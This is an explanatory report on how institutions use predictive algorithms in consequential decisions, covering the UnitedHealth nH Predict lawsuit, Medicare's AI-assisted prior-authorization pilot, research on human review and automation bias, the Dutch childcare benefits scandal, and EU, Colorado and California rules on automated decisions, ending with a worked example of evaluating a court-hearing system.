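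UnitedHealth Group and the plaintiffs suing it agree that nH Predict makes forecasts. The company's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy and help at home the patient will need, and the risk of a return to the hospital. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that it does so by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million.

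They also allege that UnitedHealth turned the forecast into a limit. By their account, naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days projected, and it disciplined or fired employees who departed from the projections. It is unclear from that wording whether the target applied to each patient or to an average over many. In the example of the 100 patients, someone who needed 40 days could still get them if 19 days was the average, but not if it was the limit for each patient.

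The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth covered his nursing care from July 1 to July 20 and then stopped, saying more days were not medically necessary. The plaintiffs say he was still weak and had only recently begun physical therapy, and that his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth admits the dates of coverage but denies that it used a 1% target or punished employees for departing from the projections.

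UnitedHealth says that only doctors deny care, and that they judge each patient by Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, can approve care but must refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors. The coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to plan patients' discharge and to help choose when to review whether a stay is still necessary.

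Even on this account, the forecast could affect who loses coverage, because it influences when someone asks whether care should end. That would do little harm if the coordinators and doctors felt free to approve a longer stay, but more harm if the company judged them by how closely stays matched the forecast. A sample naviHealth report quoted by Medical Xpress (2023) states that the patient's health plan received it "for consideration in authorizing care", which fits either side's account.

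The *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The finding doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, and either could also have led to more denials. The court also accepted, for the purpose of deciding which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over, that the company does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term hospitals.

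### The "90% error rate"

The lawsuit is famous for the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this figure on their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even if the figure is right, it is not the program's error rate. nH Predict predicts days in a nursing facility, so measuring its error would require comparing the predicted days with the days patients turned out to need.

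A reversal rate also covers only appealed denials, which are not a random sample. Patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a relative who can handle the paperwork, and this makes denials in general look worse than they are. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, so some of the worst mistakes may never reach a reviewer. A reversal may also rest on medical records that the insurer didn't have when it issued the denial.

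Across Medicare Advantage, plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded, so about 10% of all denials were overturned. If every denial had been appealed, the share overturned could have been anywhere from about 10% to 98%, because nobody knows how appeals of the remaining denials would have turned out.

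The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a report on a different kind of insurance, the plans people buy through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. The plaintiffs' own cases also fit poorly with a 90% reversal rate. Lokken's appeals failed, and outside reviewers rejected those of two other plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry. A fourth, Glennette Kell, won an appeal in September 2023 and lost the next one two weeks later. However, people who win their appeals have less reason to sue, so these patients are not a random sample.

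### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and bad faith, and did not require them to complete Medicare's long appeals process first (DLA Piper, 2025). UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about claims. The remaining question is whether the company broke that promise by using nH Predict instead.

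In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the program works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and doctors, which may show whether they were free to depart from the forecast. It does not have to disclose the source code or the data.

The plaintiffs have also argued, since they sued in 2023, that customers overpaid. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they say that the premium was meant to pay for a proper review of each claim, so a plan that left that review to a program was worth less. On September 1, 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add the defense that courts cannot second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

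No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage, or whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of other customers. Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for a class action and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September the court asked both sides to propose later dates. Humana, another large insurer, faces similar allegations about the same program in *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023).

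### Laws that leave denials to clinicians

In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, told Medicare Advantage plans that they may use software to predict the length of a patient's stay but may not end the patient's care because of the prediction alone. Plans must consider the patient's own condition, not just the average for other patients.

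Several states have passed laws for the insurers they regulate:

- **California**, since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary. AI tools used in such reviews must take account of the patient's own history and may not rely solely on data about a group.
- **Texas**, since September 2025, forbids the use of an automated system to make such a denial, even in part.
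- **Arizona**, since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent medical judgment.

These laws would not have settled the dispute over nH Predict, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth also says that doctors already make every denial.

A required signature doesn't guarantee a careful review. In another lawsuit that Potter describes, patients allege that a system at the insurer Cigna let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the case. If the allegation is true, a clinician formally made each decision but can't have read the file. A regulator could detect this by recording how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

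### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare has rarely required patients to get approval before treatment. On January 1, 2026, CMS began requiring it for a list of procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The list includes steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI.

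In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson (2026) reports that AI companies can earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. As safeguards, CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial and takes away a company's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The second safeguard works only if patients appeal. Suppose a company wrongly denies 100 requests and, as in Medicare Advantage, 12 patients appeal. Even if all 12 win, the company keeps its payment for the other 88, unless their doctors resubmit the requests and succeed. The company would have the same incentive to deny requests if it used no AI.

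The strongest evidence on the pilot so far is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes its results for the first six months. Use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states compared with other states, and use of other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The decline in targeted services began immediately, according to *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026).

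The data also included patients who were not on Medicare, so the effect on patients in the pilot may have been larger. If half the procedures were for other patients and their care did not change, a 20% drop overall would mean a 40% drop among pilot patients.

The study shows that the program reduced care, but not whether patients needed the care they missed. Levin-Scherz calls the targeted services low-value but notes that some patients may benefit from them. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from that of the approval requirement. Some doctors may have stopped requesting a procedure to avoid the extra paperwork, as they would have with paper forms.

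Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems with their reviews, including backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the program, sued for them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), written for the same group, describes about 1,000 pages of other records that include reports of harm to patients. Such reports show that something may have gone wrong, but not how often. Doctors and patients also complained about the reviews in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), while federal officials defended advance approval as a way to reduce fraud and control costs.

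CMS could learn more by having independent specialists review a random sample of the denials, including ones nobody appealed, without telling them what the company had decided. Adding some approved requests would show whether the company is identifying patients who don't need a procedure or only reducing the number who get one.

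## Deciding where such systems may be used

Institutions usually adopt a system before researchers, journalists or lawyers find its faults. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis alarm before outsiders tested it, and Medicare's pilot was running in six states before anyone could tell whether its reviewers were turning down the right requests. Wang and colleagues want institutions to look for faults before they adopt systems that base decisions on predictions about people. Others would compare each system with the people it replaces, or accept any system that leaves the final decision to a person.

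### Illegitimate by default

Wang and colleagues' argument covers only systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome and that lead to a decision about an individual. It covers a college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions, but not one that admits everyone above a certain test score or one whose program imitates admissions officers' past choices.

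To find real examples, the researchers searched 387 sources, including New York Times articles, papers from a large machine-learning conference and contests on the data-science website Kaggle. They found 47 possible cases and chose eight that were in use, well documented, widespread and important in people's lives. Two are COMPAS and Optum's cost-based program. The other six predict child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of school, loan repayment, suicide and life-insurance risk.

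They checked each system for seven flaws that, they argue, developers can't easily remove by redesigning it.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student at high risk of dropping out may be moving to another city, so extra help would not keep her |
| The recorded target differs from the real goal | Police may want more speeding tickets, while the public wants safer roads |
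| The training data differ from the cases in use | A lender knows only how people who got a loan repaid it |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | People commit some crimes on the spur of the moment |
| Error rates differ between groups | See the calculation below |
| People can't contest the result | A fault distorted some scores in a child-protection tool, and the families had no way to find out |
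| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to protect their kidney function |

The flaw involving groups follows from arithmetic. Suppose a score rates people as high or low risk, and two groups have different re-arrest rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Of these, arrested again | 30 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
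| Rated low risk | 50 | 75 |
| Of these, arrested again | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Rated high risk, among those not arrested | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A high rating means a 60% risk in both groups, so the score is equally well calibrated for both. But people in group A who stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to have a high rating as those in the other group who do. When base rates differ, only a score that predicts perfectly can be calibrated for both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in each.

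The same arithmetic applies to a judge who sorts defendants into high and low risk, so it isn't a reason to prefer judges. Wang and colleagues object that a formula fixes one definition of fairness, while human decision-makers can keep arguing about which errors matter most.

They found at least some evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems, which makes 56 findings. They marked 34 of these as resting on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for the life-insurance tool, and attribute this largely to companies' secrecy. They chose the systems for their importance and drew up the list of flaws from past controversies, so the findings don't measure how common the flaws are elsewhere. The findings also don't measure how much harm each flaw does, and a system could have all seven and still make better decisions than the process it replaced.

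They derived a rubric of 27 questions from the flaws, with two to five on each. Developers and the institutions that use their systems would have to answer these before going ahead, and community groups could use the same questions to challenge them. The required justification would be stronger for governments than for companies, for severe consequences than for mild ones, and for burdens such as detention than for opportunities such as a place at graduate school. It would also be stronger where people can't go elsewhere, as in court, than where they can, as when applying for jobs.

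Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft. In the 2024 journal version, they argue instead that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

### Compared with what?

Supporters of prediction tools reply that when a system is rejected, people still have to make the decisions. If a county turns down a risk score because its developer can't answer the 27 questions, judges will continue to decide without it, and most of them couldn't answer those questions about their own decisions either. In the mid-Atlantic city, 90% of judges did worse than the score when they overrode it. Requiring proof only for new methods can keep a bad practice in place just because it is old.

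This is a strong argument for measuring the human process, but the comparison has limits. It requires a fair estimate of what would have happened under other decisions, which the records often can't provide. A better average can also hide who suffers from the remaining mistakes. And if only the judge and the score are compared, people may overlook text-message reminders, which could prevent missed hearings without jailing anyone.

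Wang and colleagues suggest several other options. A college or research funder could draw lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which would be more honest than pretending to know who will succeed. An agency could also use simple public categories, as the United States did when covid-19 vaccines were scarce and it gave priority by age, occupation and health. People could understand these categories, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come, though a model might have ranked people more precisely by their risk of death. The categories also allowed for reasons other than risk, such as what the public owed to health workers.

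The two sides disagree less than it appears from their slogans. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would fail to fix its flaws or cause other serious harm. They also object less to a model that picks out the riskiest 1% of joint-replacement patients than to one that decides all such operations. All four later co-wrote the working paper with Liu and colleagues that proposes judging a system by its effects on people. So the default rule determines who has to produce evidence, and that evidence should compare the system with the existing process. A developer who shows that people do better with a system than with the best available alternative should be able to satisfy both sides.

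### Human review as a safeguard

Most institutions avoid this dispute by letting the system advise and a person decide. The studies of judges and hiring managers found that people often override good recommendations for bad reasons, and they also follow bad recommendations.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that the evidence did not support the policies' shared assumption that people can do this. He also argued that the requirement does harm because it makes faulty systems look safe and lets agencies and vendors blame the human overseer.

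Later experiments support the first conclusion. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

Explaining a model's predictions may not protect users from its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and about 11 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Pictures showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop.

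A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a problem for policies that treat human review as a permanent safeguard, because reviewers will add less as the systems improve, unless they know something the system doesn't.

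Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. When a technical fault distorted some scores, the workers were less likely to follow the wrong ones, as De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020. They could also read what the caller had said and look up the family's records. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the score alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and that the workers' decisions cut the gap to 9 points. The smaller gap shows that the workers weren't just approving the score, though it doesn't prove that they investigated the right families.

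These cases suggest some conditions for useful review:

- The reviewer sees evidence the system lacks, or at least the original file and not just a summary of it.
- She writes down her own view before she sees the recommendation. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), designs that made people think first reduced blind agreement, although participants liked them least.
- She has the time and authority to disagree, and her employer doesn't penalize her for it.
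- The institution tests her with planted errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and it tracks how her overrides turn out.

Time for careful review is often cut first. If an agency handles 10,000 cases a year and a careful review takes 30 minutes, it needs 5,000 hours of review, or about three full-time reviewers. If it hires only one, she has about ten minutes per case. Wang and colleagues argue that appeals can also use up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.

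Green would therefore require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human review works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the system.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, human review did little to protect thousands of families. In 2013 the tax authority began using a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and an official checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the official got no information about why an application had scored high.

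Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. If a family received €10,000 in benefits and couldn't prove that it had paid the last €400 of its own share, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. Parents it accused of serious negligence or intent could also lose the right to repay in installments. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out.

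Wang and colleagues recount that the authority wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud, and that some ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions were based on incorrect data. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

People and laws caused much of the harm, though Wang and colleagues attribute the false accusations to the algorithm. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. Officials chose the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which would have been unfair even with a perfectly accurate model, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

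The scandal is therefore better evidence about contesting decisions than about prediction. Parents could file an objection, but they didn't know what they were accused of and couldn't correct data they hadn't seen. The courts applied the rule instead of questioning it. A working appeals process would have helped the families, and a rising number of successful appeals would have been a sign to the authority that something was wrong.

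### European law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

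The word "solely" in the EU's rule on automated decisions leaves a loophole, since a company can add an employee who approves whatever the program recommends. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the applicant's score. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would be responsible for a decision that only the agency could explain, and the agency would not have to explain it.

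In a 2025 case about a refused mobile-phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of which data affected the result and how, and that giving them a formula isn't enough.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Its list of high-risk uses covers law, hiring, insurance and health care unevenly.

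| Field | Covered as high-risk | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Helping judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case | Purely administrative tasks |
| Hiring | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates | Some narrow preparatory tasks that involve no profiling |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Car insurance, and private insurers' decisions on claims |
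| Health care | Emergency triage, eligibility for public health services, and medical devices that need outside assessment | Software that falls outside these groups |

The list mostly leaves out decisions on insurance claims, the riskier use of forecasts in that industry. It does include decisions to grant or reclaim public benefits, so it would cover a new version of the Dutch model.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of the listed uses. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they will now start on December 2, 2027, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards on how to comply are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard,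 on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only given itself more time.

A few prohibitions have applied since February 2025. One bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. It does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

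The Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on machines. The experiments with radiologists and clinicians give reason to doubt that this awareness changes what people do.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced the law in May. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new version drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments.

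Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. It covers systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The institution must tell people about the system, and after a bad outcome it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then correct false data and ask for "meaningful human review", as far as this is commercially reasonable.

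The law defines such a review in unusual detail. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the work, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". These requirements are close to the conditions under which review has worked, except that the law does not require anyone to measure whether the reviews catch mistakes.

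Of the four fields, hiring is the only one the law covers fully. The law doesn't list bail or sentencing among the decisions it covers. It treats insurers that are subject to the state's 2021 law on unfair discrimination as compliant in their insurance business, and it exempts most health-care providers and health plans except as employers. People can correct their data but not a prediction or score. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

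The law's detailed rules were still a draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses should have at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The state had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

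California's rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but cover fewer systems (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They apply only if a system replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's also covers systems that guide or assist it. A California company can stay outside the rules by having a person who understands the output, analyzes it with other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. Companies covered by the rules must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer.

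None of these laws requires an institution to show that people do better with the system than without it, so an institution that wants to know will have to do more than the law requires.

### A worked example: missed court hearings

Suppose a county issues an arrest warrant after every missed hearing, about 2,000 times a year. A company offers a system to make this policy less harsh by recommending either a warrant or a new hearing date in each case. The system would use a predictive model to estimate the defendant's chance of missing the next hearing and a language model to read the file.

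**Does the decision need a prediction or a causal effect?** The court has to choose between a warrant and a new date, so it needs to know how each would affect attendance. The score only estimates who will miss another hearing. That is enough to decide whom the staff should phone first, provided that a call helps people or at least does no harm, so the county uses the score only for that.

**How often is the deciding fact missing from the file?** Staff pick 200 past cases at random and try to find out why the defendant didn't come to court. In 70, they find a reason that should have prevented the warrant. In 40 of those, the reason was in the file, such as in a hospital note or a returned letter. In the other 30, staff learned it only by phone. So in about 15% of cases, give or take 5 percentage points, neither a person nor a model could justify the right decision from the file alone. That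 is about 300 people a year in the county. A better model wouldn't help them, so the court requires someone to try to call before any warrant is issued.

To test whether the system's answers track the facts in the file, the county prepares 100 pairs of files, with and without a decisive fact. The system recommends a new date in 92 of the files that contain the fact and in 25 of those that don't. The difference between these rates, its selectivity, is 0.67, compared with 0.60 for judges who read the same files. The county also looks at the eight files in which the system missed the fact. In six, a hospital note was near the end of a very long file. The county then has the system search for such notes separately and repeats the test on new pairs.

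The system may set a new hearing date on its own, because a mistake usually just leads to another missed hearing, but it may never issue a warrant. If it recommends one, a judge reads the file and records her own view before she sees the recommendation. The system must hand a case over to a person if a letter came back undelivered, the file mentions illness or custody elsewhere, or repeated runs give different answers.

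**How can people appeal?** Every warrant notice gives the reason, the facts behind it and a phone number. A defendant who calls with an explanation gets a decision from a different judge within two working days, and the police don't act on the warrant until then. Some people will never call, so the court also rechecks a random sample of warrants each month. When it finds an error, it looks for other cases with the same cause.

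To test whether the new system helps, the county could assign missed hearings at random to three groups. The first would get the old automatic warrant, the second a new date and a text message with no AI, and the third the new system. Without the second group, the county might credit the software for an improvement that came from the text messages.

Suppose 30% of defendants miss their next hearing under one approach and 25% under another. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

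n = 7.85 × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250 people

Three groups need 3,750 people, so the trial takes almost two years. The county also counts nights in jail and new arrests, since a system could improve attendance by jailing more people. Before the trial starts, the county publishes what it will do for each possible result. If the system does no better than the new date and the text message, the county keeps the new date and the message and cancels the contract.
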